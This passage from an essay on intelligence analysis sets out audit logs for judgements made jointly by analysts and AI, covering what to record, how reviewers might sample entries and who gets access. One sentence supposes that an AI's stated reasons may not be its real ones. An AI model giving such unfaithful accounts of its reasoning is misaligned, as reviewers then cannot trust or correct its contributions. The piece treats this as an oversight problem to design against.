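To divide responsibility in this way, investigators have to know what happened. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must automatically log events while they run, but a list of events is not enough to reconstruct an argument. For the port judgement, the record should show:

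- who proposed each explanation, and when;
- which explanations the analyst or the AI dropped, on what evidence, and who agreed;
- the prompts, and the version of the model that answered them;
- which sources each of them opened, and which the analyst knew only from a summary;
- every change to the probability or the level of confidence.

From this record, a reviewer could see that on Tuesday the AI proposed dropping the garrison explanation and the analyst agreed within a minute. Pfaff recommends marking AI contributions and describing the prompts, which would supply part of this record, but a reviewer would also need the rejected ideas and the analyst's reasons.

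The log that The Cipher Brief proposed in *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes furthest. It records each piece of information with its source, the action the system took to find it, and the decisions analysts made about it. It also preserves each judgement as the analyst first made it, so nobody can soften it later, and the agency scores the judgement once the outcome is known. When a judgement proves wrong, reviewers can look for the weighting or link that caused the mistake. The proposal comes from practitioners who are building such a system. They don't claim it makes analysts more accurate, and they acknowledge they haven't yet proved it over a long period.

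Their design also leaves judgement to people, so it avoids the hardest part of joint work. For an AI teammate, the log can record what the AI wrote, what it had read and what happened next. The log should record the AI's stated reasons as claims to check, because they may not be its real ones.

Software can record most of this with little effort. It takes more work for the analyst to write down her own reasons and for someone to read the record. Suppose a week on the port question produces 400 entries. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would need more than three hours to read them all, and few supervisors would do that for every paper. The reviewer could instead spend half an hour reading the 20 entries in which someone added, dropped or reranked an explanation, plus 40 chosen at random from the rest. But if 10 of the other 380 entries contained a serious mistake, the random sample would miss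 all 10 about a third of the time.

A log that nobody reads may be worse than no log, because it lets an agency claim that its work is open to review. Directive 203 already requires each agency to evaluate its products regularly, so agencies could reduce this risk by having the evaluators examine the log behind each paper they select. When a judgement is as serious as a warning of invasion, someone with the authority to hold it back should read the log before the judgement goes out.

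Access to the full log also needs limits, both to keep managers from browsing abandoned ideas and because a searchable record of every source and explanation would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. The agency could restrict the log to evaluators and investigators and give the minister a short note with the judgement. The note would list which parts of the reasoning began with the AI and which of those the analyst had checked against the original reports.
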